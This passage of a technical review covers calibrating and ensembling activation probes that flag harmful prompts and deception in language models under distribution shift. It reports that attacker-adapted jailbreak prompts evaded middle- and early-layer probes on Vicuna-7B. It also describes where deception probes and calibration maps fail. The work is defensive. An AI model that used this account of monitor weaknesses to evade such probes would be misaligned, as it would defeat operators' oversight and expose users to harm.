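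Ensemble members therefore need to differ in how they respond to new attacks, as well as in their random errors. Probes can read different layers, token positions or language models. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, trains one linear probe on each of six layers and averages their sigmoid outputs. All six layers passed a check meant to exclude any whose probe barely learned the training data. The main score is the average output on a lie minus the average output on a truthful answer. This difference can rank answers, but it isn't a probability.

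Probes can also specialise. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to system prompt wording. The best single probe for all types of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results improved it by 0.108, which is an upper limit because an operator usually doesn't know which type will appear.

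Averaging dilutes the scores of specialised probes. If one probe in ten detects an attack and gives it 0.98 while the other nine give 0.02, the average is 0.12. An operator who refuses above 5% would still refuse the attack, but one who refuses above 50% would not. Taking the highest score would preserve the 0.98 but cause more false alarms. If ten probes each flag 1% of benign inputs independently, at least one of them will flag 9.6% of benign inputs.

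### Calibrating before or after averaging

Calibrating every member of an ensemble and then averaging their scores can still leave the ensemble badly calibrated. Suppose half of all inputs are harmful, and two calibrated probes make independent errors within each class. If both score a prompt at 0.8, each score corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are 16 to 1, so the prompt is 94% likely to be harmful, but the average score is still 0.8.

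*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an ensemble's confidence in its chosen class can't exceed the average confidence of its members in theirs. So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident overall. Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

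| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Average of raw networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single network after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Average of separately scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members separately raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.059 to 0.132. With the ensemble's accuracy at 78.4%, that ECE implies an average confidence of about 65%, which is lower than even a single network's accuracy.

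Fitting the map to the ensemble's output matters more than whether scaling comes before or after averaging. One can apply a shared temperature to every member before averaging and still choose the temperature that makes the average most accurate. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports nearly the same log loss for this method as for scaling after averaging, and Rahaman and Thiery also found the two comparable.

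Combining scaling with ensembling does not always improve calibration. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared separate and shared temperatures on four tasks and preferred the shared one, but its gains were often modest. On their only two-class task, which had about 4,100 examples, a shared temperature could make calibration worse. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022), scaling before averaging was much worse than plain averaging on one dataset, and scaling after averaging helped inconsistently.

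These results mostly concern familiar data, and distribution shift complicates the advice. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1, so calibration raised its confidence. As with the newer image models discussed earlier, this removes underconfidence that might have protected the ensemble from overconfidence under a large shift.

Their one calibration test under shift showed no such harm. On photographs with added noise, ECE was 0.066 for single networks, 0.151 for the raw ensemble and 0.017 for the calibrated ensemble. But they had trained these networks on blends of two images, which tends to make networks underconfident, and the noise lowered the ensemble's accuracy only from about 70% to 65%. The ensemble was still underconfident after the shift, so raising its confidence was still the right correction. An attack that fools most members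 would require lowering the ensemble's confidence instead.

### Linear probes on satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues tested ensembles of linear probes. They trained probes on 16 frozen image encoders, including eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, to classify scenes in four datasets. They then added simulated clouds at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at level three and 15% at level five.

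Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of five probes trained with different random seeds. The alternative was to fit a temperature on 400 clear images and then freeze it. On clear images, the raw probes had an ECE of 0.034 for satellite encoders and 0.038 for general ones. The table shows average ECE under cloud, with the changes for each encoder averaged within its group.

| | Satellite encoders, level 3 | Satellite encoders, level 5 | General encoders, level 3 | General encoders, level 5 |
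|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Five probes | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The ensembles removed about a tenth of the error for satellite encoders and almost none for general ones. At level five, the ensembles worsened calibration for five of the seven general encoders. Three satellite encoders accounted for nearly 90% of the satellite group's improvement at that level.

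Even this modest gain may not come from averaging. Lehmann and colleagues trained the single probes with L-BFGS, an optimiser that normally converges closely on the minimum of a convex loss, but trained the ensemble members with AdamW, which takes noisy steps and shrinks the weights differently. The two methods can yield probes with different confidence before any averaging. This is a plausible explanation for the largest gains, since five probes fitted to the same convex problem should be similar. Comparing the ensemble with a single AdamW probe would separate the effect of averaging from that of the training method.

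Discarding the single probes' 10% least confident predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain fell to about zero as the shift grew more severe. By then, the probes' confidence was as high on their mistakes as on their correct answers.

### Gaussian-process probes

A Gaussian-process probe replaces the single weight vector with a probability distribution over possible classifiers. In the linear version, training narrows the distribution of weights along directions that the training data cover and leaves it wide elsewhere. The probe therefore becomes less certain about an input that shifts along an uncovered direction. An ensemble of resampled probes does not, because all its probes have zero weight in those directions.

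If an input's logit has mean m and variance u under this distribution, its average probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πu/8)).

With m = −4 and no uncertainty, the probability of harm is 0.02. With a standard deviation of 4, it rises to about 0.19, and an operator who refuses above 5% would refuse the prompt. The formula also raises the probability of harm for unfamiliar benign prompts, so the operator would refuse more harmless requests.

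Lehmann and colleagues fitted an approximate Gaussian-process probe to the same frozen features. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed error, which is average confidence minus accuracy, and kept accuracy comparable. But on clear images it raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.108. It also needed more computation, and it needed careful tuning because their first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

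This trade-off may suit a service that expects severe shifts, but an operator can't assume that another calibration step would remove it. If the higher error on clear images comes from underconfidence, a temperature fitted on those images would raise confidence on all images and undo part of the improvement on cloudy ones.

A probability near the middle can come from uncertainty about the right classifier or from fuzziness in the concept itself. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) presents a probe that measures the two separately. In the paper's experiments, these measures detected unfamiliar data as well as classic methods did. An operator could use the distinction to send unfamiliar prompts for labelling and familiar but ambiguous ones to a policy specialist.

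### New topics and adaptive attacks

Ensembles have helped some probes rank examples better on new topics. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tests probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty on eight unfamiliar test sets. On average, the better of two single linear probes scored 60.8 (higher is better), an ensemble of probes scored 64.9, and a second ensemble, which the paper labels "task", scored 67.3. On familiar biographies, the task ensemble scored lower than the single probe (68.4 against 72.4), so its advantage appeared only after the shift. The probe ensemble scored 8.7 points higher than the single probe on films but 2.2 points lower on events.

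Unlike a shift to a new topic, an attack is designed to evade the probes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed put two linear probes on the language model Vicuna-7B, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of 805 general instructions, then tested the probes on plain harmful prompts and on prompts an attacker had adapted to each probe.

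| | Middle-layer probe | Early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on plain prompts | 0.933 | 0.643 |
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | 89 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Adapted harmful prompts blocked | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Benign prompts blocked, calibration collection | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign prompts blocked, JailbreakBench | 26% | 7% |
| Benign prompts blocked, OR-Bench | 15% | 1% |

The adapted prompts lowered the scores of both probes, as in the example where all three logits move to −4. The middle-layer probe scored every adapted prompt at −10.5 or lower, well below its threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold enough to catch even the highest-scoring adapted prompt would block at least 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, since the probe already blocks that many.

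Blocking every prompt that either probe flagged did not reduce the attack success rate, which was 75%, compared with 73% against the middle-layer probe alone and 74% with no safeguard. The middle-layer probe also failed on prompts that weren't tailored to it, blocking only 30 of 700 that the attacker had adapted to other safeguards or to the unprotected model.

Different layers therefore don't guarantee different errors under attack. If two filters miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same prompts, both miss with probability

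p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5. Combining these probes gains nothing, because each missed every attack.

On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 adapted prompts, but the attacker had succeeded against the unprotected model on only one of those 48 requests. An ensemble's block rate can therefore overstate the protection it adds, because the rate includes attacks that would have failed anyway.

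A different kind of classifier, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters trained to judge prompts and replies, did much better on Vicuna. It blocked 96% of the adapted prompts and reduced the attack's success rate to 3%. A second type of attack, which tried far fewer prompts, succeeded 19% of the time, so the classifier's advantage also depended on the type of attack.

Adding more safeguards would cause many of ordinary users' harmless requests to be refused. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, including the two probes and the separate classifier. The combination refused 83% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, compared with the 60% expected from tests of each safeguard alone. Some of the safeguards change how the model generates its reply, so together they caused refusals that none caused alone. An operator who measures false alarms for each safeguard separately can therefore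 underestimate the total.

Anthropic's results also favour combining different kinds of classifier. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared to pick up signals that complemented those of separate fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the two could be more robust than using either alone. The probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the other classifier processes the text with its own weights, so an attack that changes the activations does not necessarily evade both.

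## Experiments with shift-aware calibration

Calibration methods designed for distribution shift differ mainly in whether they need no target data, unlabelled target inputs, or a few target labels. Most of the evidence comes from images, where several methods reduce calibration error. The methods that use only unlabelled inputs are likely to fail on a new attack family, because their assumptions rule out the kind of change the attack causes.

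### Calibrating on noisy examples

An operator with no target data can distort the calibration examples before fitting the calibration map. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues add random noise to each calibration image. The noise has ten levels, spaced so that the classifier's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal value to chance. They then fit a standard map to the noisy images.

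They tested 11 networks on other distortions, such as rotation and blur. Averaged over the networks, adding noise to the calibration images lowered ECE from 0.152 to 0.060 for isotonic regression and from 0.106 to 0.074 for temperature scaling. The uncalibrated networks had an average ECE of 0.153, so isotonic regression without the noise barely reduced it. For two networks, the noise made temperature scaling worse.

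On undistorted images, temperature scaling fitted to noisy examples was about as badly calibrated as the raw network, while isotonic regression kept its low error. A single temperature probably can't suit both easy and hard images. Zou and colleagues also found that noise can worsen calibration under mild shift. When they fitted a smooth calibration curve to noisy examples, ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on one set of new ImageNet photographs but fell from 0.131 to 0.029 on artistic renditions of the same classes.

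A probe's builder could add noise to the activations. In the earlier Gaussian example, benign scores average 0, familiar attacks 3 and new attacks 1.5. If the noise doubles the variance of the scores in both classes, Platt scaling gives log-odds of 1.5s − 2.25, while the correct log-odds for the new attacks are 1.5s − 1.125. The slope is right because the noise happens to be the right size. Platt scaling still understates the odds of harm by a factor of three at every score, because the noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, while the new attacks only lower them.

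### Using distance from the training data

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, reduce confidence for inputs that lie far from the training data. At several layers of the network, they measure the distance d from the input's activations to its k-th nearest training example, with k between 10 and 200. They then divide the logits by

S(x) = w₀ + w₁d₁(x) + … + w_L·d_L(x).

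The weights are fit on ordinary source data, and w₁ to w_L cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. A standard calibration map can then be applied.

Adding this step, called density-aware calibration, to temperature scaling lowered ECE for all 12 networks in tests on distorted images. Average ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.061, with reductions for individual networks ranging from almost nothing to 0.05. The fitted method gave more weight to a few hidden layers and no weight to the final logits.

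Because S depends on the whole input, two prompts with the same score can get different probabilities, which can't happen with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Suppose a probe gives a new attack a logit of −4, or a 2% probability of harm. If S is 2, the logit becomes −2 and the probability 12%, so an operator who refuses prompts above 5% would refuse this one. But a harmless prompt with the same score and the same distances also gets 12%. Like temperature scaling, the method can't move an attack from below 50% to above it.

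### Learning from several known domains

A builder with datasets from several domains can measure how the right calibration varies between them. Yu, Bates and colleagues, in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fit a separate temperature to each known domain. They then train a linear regression to predict a temperature for each new input from its activations. The method should work if the new domain resembles a mixture of the known ones.

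The table gives the average ECE on unseen domains for a ResNet-50. The single temperature comes from all the known domains together.

| Unseen domains | No calibration | Single temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ImageNet photographs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmark photographs from new sources | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

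The ImageNet test is easy because the known domains contained the mildest and most severe distortions, and the unseen ones lay in between. The cell images are a fairer test. Yu and colleagues fitted the method on four experiments and tested it on 14 others, where it removed more than half of the error that remained after scaling with a single temperature.

Varying the temperature can't correct for a dataset style that moves all scores up or down. One could also predict an offset from the activations, but adding a linear function of the activations to a linear score gives another linear score, so the builder would in effect have trained a new probe.

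In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) fit a single "worst-domain" isotonic map that minimises the squared error in whichever known domain has the largest error. They compare it with ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled domains. Their task closest to detecting harmfulness was classifying online comments as toxic. On that task, ordinary isotonic regression raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 63.7% to 77.0%, and the worst-domain map raised it to 79.0%. On tissue images from a new hospital, both methods raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%.

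A non-decreasing map can change yes-or-no decisions only by changing where the probability crosses 50%, so these gains came from better thresholds. The main results report accuracy on the test domains but not calibration error, so they don't show whether the probabilities also improved.

Wald and colleagues also prove a condition under which calibration on known domains guarantees calibration on new ones. Their Gaussian model has d features whose relation to the label changes between domains. A linear classifier that is calibrated on more than 2d sufficiently varied domains must ignore all of these features. If these features were the 16 dataset-identifying directions that Fomin deleted, the theorem would require at least 33 datasets, each with both classes. Fomin had 18, and many contained only one class.

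### Natural shifts and unrelated images

The most thorough comparison of these methods under natural shifts is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), who trained 420 models on eight tasks. Two tasks involved new subtypes of familiar objects, one wildlife photographs from new places, and one drawings and other image types instead of photographs. The other four were medical, with changes of scanner, patient population or staining method. Two of these, chest X-rays and tissue slides, had only two classes.

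Adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set was the most effective change for single models. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images gave a good balance between familiar and shifted data. Maps fitted with these photographs had the best ECE and Brier scores under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, even though textures look nothing like X-rays.

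Specialised methods added little to this. One energy-based method designed for shift sets a temperature for each input. It had performed very well in earlier work, but it also used unrelated images. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave temperature scaling the same images, it did at least as well. Once they accounted for the use of these images, they found no significant difference between the calibration maps.

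Density-aware calibration helped consistently on artificially distorted images, but its effects under natural shift were mixed. It helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on three other tasks, and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with some calibration maps.

The texture photographs often made calibration worse on familiar data, sometimes substantially. Five of the eight tasks showed some trade-off between calibration on familiar and shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed the training and fitted no calibration map. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which both discourage confident predictions, together gave the lowest raw ECE on seven of the eight tasks. With a calibration map, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

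Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever map they used. Texture photographs still helped these models, which is encouraging for probes on pretrained language models. For ensembles of three models, though, the photographs often made calibration under shift worse. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging worked best for these ensembles under shift, although scaling after averaging was better on familiar data. The underconfidence of such ensembles, discussed earlier, may offset the overconfidence caused by a shift.

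A harmfulness probe has no obvious equivalent of the texture photographs. A picture of tree bark belongs to none of the classes in a chest X-ray task, so any confident prediction about it is wrong. Every text, however, is either harmful or harmless. A cake recipe is unrelated to jailbreaks, but it is still a correct example of a benign prompt, and adding a thousand recipes to the calibration data would mostly lower the map's estimate of how common harmful prompts are.

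### Corrections that use unlabelled inputs

Zou and colleagues use unlabelled target data to choose between two maps. They fit the first map to the ordinary calibration set and the second to a hard subset with ten misclassified examples for every correct one. Their method, the adaptive calibrator ensemble, averages the two maps' logits. The weight on the ordinary map is

α = average confidence on the target data / average confidence on the calibration data.

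With temperature scaling on a ResNet-152, this method lowered ECE from 0.158 to 0.104 on sketches and from 0.105 to 0.067 on artistic renditions. It improved calibration in 15 of 18 combinations of map and shifted dataset, and did not harm it on familiar images. A probe would need a less extreme hard subset. With ten errors for every correct answer, a two-class classifier does much worse than guessing on that subset, so unrestricted Platt scaling would probably fit a negative slope.

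To correct for covariate shift, importance weighting weights each labelled source example by p_target(x)/p_source(x) before refitting the calibration map. A common way to estimate this ratio is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. When the two samples are the same size, the weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target. The method requires the source data to contain every kind of target input, a condition called overlapping support.

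Prevalence correction by expectation-maximisation assumes label shift. Marco Saerens and colleagues published the procedure in 2002. It starts from the source prevalence π_source and the frozen map's logit Lᵢ for each target input, then repeats two steps:

qᵢ = σ(Lᵢ + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(π_source/(1 − π_source)))

π = average of all qᵢ.

The first step corrects each probability for the current estimate of prevalence, π, and the second updates that estimate. The steps repeat until π stops changing, and the operator then keeps the corrected probabilities. The calculation needs no labels because it estimates prevalence from the mix of high and low scores.

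Afrin and Shihab tested importance weighting and prevalence correction on language-model judges that estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They first built artificial shifts that satisfied each method's assumptions. Importance weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as much as the exact weights did. Prevalence correction lowered it from 0.233 to 0.214, but using the true prevalence would have lowered it to 0.173.

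Neither importance weighting nor prevalence correction worked when the judges moved between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarisation. The classifier that estimated the weights typically separated source questions from target questions perfectly, so there was no overlap between them to use. It gave every source question a very low probability of coming from the target, and after clipping and rescaling, the weights were almost equal. Importance-weighted Platt scaling therefore had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362. The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, was 23.9 out of 24. A value this high is normally a good sign, but here it reflected weights that carried no information. Prevalence correction gave a Brier score 0.023 worse than no calibration.

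### The same corrections on a new attack family

All three corrections fail in the Gaussian example. The frozen map's accuracy at a 50% cut-off falls from 93% to 72%, but its average confidence falls only to about 88%. Zou and colleagues' method would set the weight α to 0.95, which would barely change the map even though its slope needs to halve. They warn that confidence may not be a reliable measure of shift under adversarial attack.

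The source data contains no examples of the new family for importance weighting to upweight. The operator could weight examples by their scores, which do overlap, but this would not help because the source log-odds follow the line 3s − 4.5 exactly, so Platt scaling finds the same line whatever the weights.

Prevalence correction makes the calibration map worse. It models the new scores as a mixture of benign inputs scoring around 0 and old attacks scoring around 3. Many new attacks score low, so it counts them mostly as benign and estimates a prevalence of about 19%, when the true value is 50%. It then lowers every probability. An operator who refuses inputs with a predicted probability above 5% would miss 31% of the new attacks, compared with 16% using the frozen map.

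| Stated probability of harm at a score of | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen map, with or without importance weighting | 1.1% | 50% | 98.9% |
| Prevalence correction | 0.3% | 19% | 95.5% |
| New offset from many target labels | 9.5% | 90% | 99.9% |
| New offset and slope from many target labels | 24.5% | 75% | 96.7% |

The last row gives the correct probabilities. With the old slope of 3, the best new offset gives log-odds of 3s − 2.25, twice the correct log-odds at every score. Refitting the offset therefore corrects the average probability but leaves individual probabilities too close to 0 at low scores and too close to 1 at high scores.

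### Refitting with a few target labels

Afrin and Shihab also compared these corrections with refitting on labelled target data. Their main test used eight judges and eight kinds of task, which gave 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task. They fitted each source map on 24 labelled answers and each target map on 16. The table gives the average change in Brier score relative to the uncalibrated judge, and the share of combinations in which calibration made the score worse.

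| Method | Labels | Change in Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One source task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One source task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One source task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All tasks except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling with prevalence correction | One source task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% |
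| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab's abstract compares 9% for temperature scaling on target labels with 34% for Platt scaling on source labels, so both the labels and the calibration map differ. For temperature scaling, switching from source to target labels lowered the share only from 13% to 9%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. The switch had a much larger effect on Platt scaling, whose offset depends on how often answers were correct in the source task.

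Temperature scaling probably did well partly because the judges' raw probabilities were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The best method in the table reached about 0.243, so much of its benefit may have come from moving bad probabilities towards 50%. Doing the same would not be safe for a harmfulness probe on a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful. An uninformative score there should mean a 0.1% probability of harm, which requires a calibration map with an offset.

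A frozen calibration map did more harm when the raw probabilities were better to begin with. For four stronger judges, Platt scaling on source labels worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average, while using 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, source labels worsened the score by 0.052 and target labels improved it by 0.052.

Lower error in the probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions. Afrin and Shihab decided in advance to accept answers with a stated probability of at least 50%. When they fitted Platt scaling on all the other tasks, the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Target labels may also add little if the operator needs only a threshold, as on Luo and colleagues' WildJailbreak prompts.

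Labels are also more useful for refitting than for checking whether a frozen map has failed. Even with 1,024 target labels, Afrin and Shihab's statistical test detected only 13% of bad maps. The difference in accuracy between source and target, which also takes labels to measure, only weakly predicted whether Platt scaling would help. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, and 0.09 when another language model had written the answers.

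The number of labels an operator needs depends on the calibration map. In the Gaussian example with the new attack family, fitting to n labels gives a standard error of about 2.5/√n for the offset, measured at the middle of the score range, and about 3/√n for the slope. The slope's standard error is about 0.76 with 16 labels, so a fall in slope from 3 to 1.5 is only just detectable. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.30. Isotonic regression needs even more labels. By Rossellini and colleagues' bound, it can have at most five steps with 16 examples, or about three examples per step if it uses all five.

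Refitting both Platt parameters and allowing a negative slope would raise the AUROC on Luo and colleagues' Japanese translations from 0.228 to 0.772, close to the Chinese and French results. Refitting only the offset would leave it at 0.228.

These label counts assume that half the inputs are harmful. When harm is rare, the offset's standard error is at least about 1/√N₊, where N₊ is the number of harmful examples, so 16 harmful examples give a standard error of 0.25 at best. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 16,000 labels to contain that many. An operator could instead take harmful prompts from red-teaming and benign ones from traffic, fit both parameters, and correct the offset for prevalence. This works only if the operator has a good estimate of prevalence and the probe scores red-team attacks much as it scores real ones.

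Fitting a separate calibration map for each model can also change how the models rank against each other. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses probes to predict which language model will answer a question successfully. It trains them on English, then refits two parameters for each model on labels from several languages. Refitting preserves the order of questions for each model but can change the order of models for a given question, and therefore which model is chosen. An operator who compares scores from separately calibrated cyberattack and weapons probes could see a similar change in ranking.

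### Holding out attack families

A frozen map is too confident about new attacks partly because the builder usually fits it on families that were also in the probe's training data. The builder could instead fit it on families that the probe has not seen, using cross-validation with whole attack families as the folds:

1. Train a probe on all attack families except one. Use it to score the missing family and a set of unseen benign prompts in similar formats.
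2. Repeat this until every family has been the missing one.
3. Put the scores from the different probes on a common scale, for example by giving the same ordinary benign prompts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under each probe.
4. Fit Platt scaling to all these scores, with equal weight for each family, and correct the offset for the expected prevalence.
5. Train the final probe on all families, rescale its scores in the same way and apply the map.

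To test the procedure fairly, the builder has to exclude one more family from both the probes and the map, then measure calibration on that family. With ten families, this takes 56 probes, including the final one. Logistic regressions take little compute to fit, and the language model has to process each prompt only once.

In the Gaussian example, suppose that held-out families score 1.5 on average and half the inputs are harmful. The procedure then gives log-odds of 1.5s − 1.125. If a new family is harder and averages only 0.5, the true probability of harm at a score of 0 is 47%. The held-out map gives 24%, and the ordinary frozen map gives 1%. The held-out map still understates the odds, but by a factor of 3 instead of 79.

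Better probabilities can lead the filter to catch fewer attacks. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, the operator refuses requests with an estimated probability of harm above 5%, and both maps are correctly adjusted for prevalence. Switching to the held-out map raises the score cut-off from 2.82 to 3.39 and lowers recall on attacks with an average score of 1.5 from 9% to 3%. This is the better decision under the operator's stated trade-off between missed attacks and wrongly refused requests, because the probe's evidence is too weak to justify refusing more harmless requests. The filter then prevents only about 1% of the losses that the operator would have without it, so the operator needs a better probe.

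The procedure assumes that future attack families will differ from the known ones about as much as the known ones differ from each other. If ten known families and the next one were all random draws, the next would have a 1/11 (9%) chance of being the hardest. Attackers look for families that the filter misses, so the true risk is probably higher. A pooled map can also be wrong for every family if the families' errors go in opposite directions, as they did on some of Fomin's left-out datasets.

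No published study appears to have tested this procedure on a harmfulness probe. In one of the closest tests, Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature on all tasks except the target. This improved the average Brier score slightly more than a temperature fitted on a single source task, but made the score worse in more cases (17% against 13%). *Escalate or Close* also held out attack families, but evaluated the maps' calibration on known families.

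*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) presents a detector that raises an alarm when it detects a change in a stream of prompts, but doesn't estimate the probability of harm. The detector computes a p-value for each prompt against every known source. Its threshold is set without data from a held-out source of jailbreaks, and is the smallest that keeps false alarms below set limits, both when prompts come from one known source and when they switch from one known source to another. An operator could use such an alarm to decide when to collect labels and refit the calibration map.

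Fomin's leave-one-out experiment may already have produced the scores needed for a first test of held-out calibration. Researchers could fit one calibration map to those scores and test it on a further excluded dataset to measure how much of the error comes from calibrating on familiar attacks.
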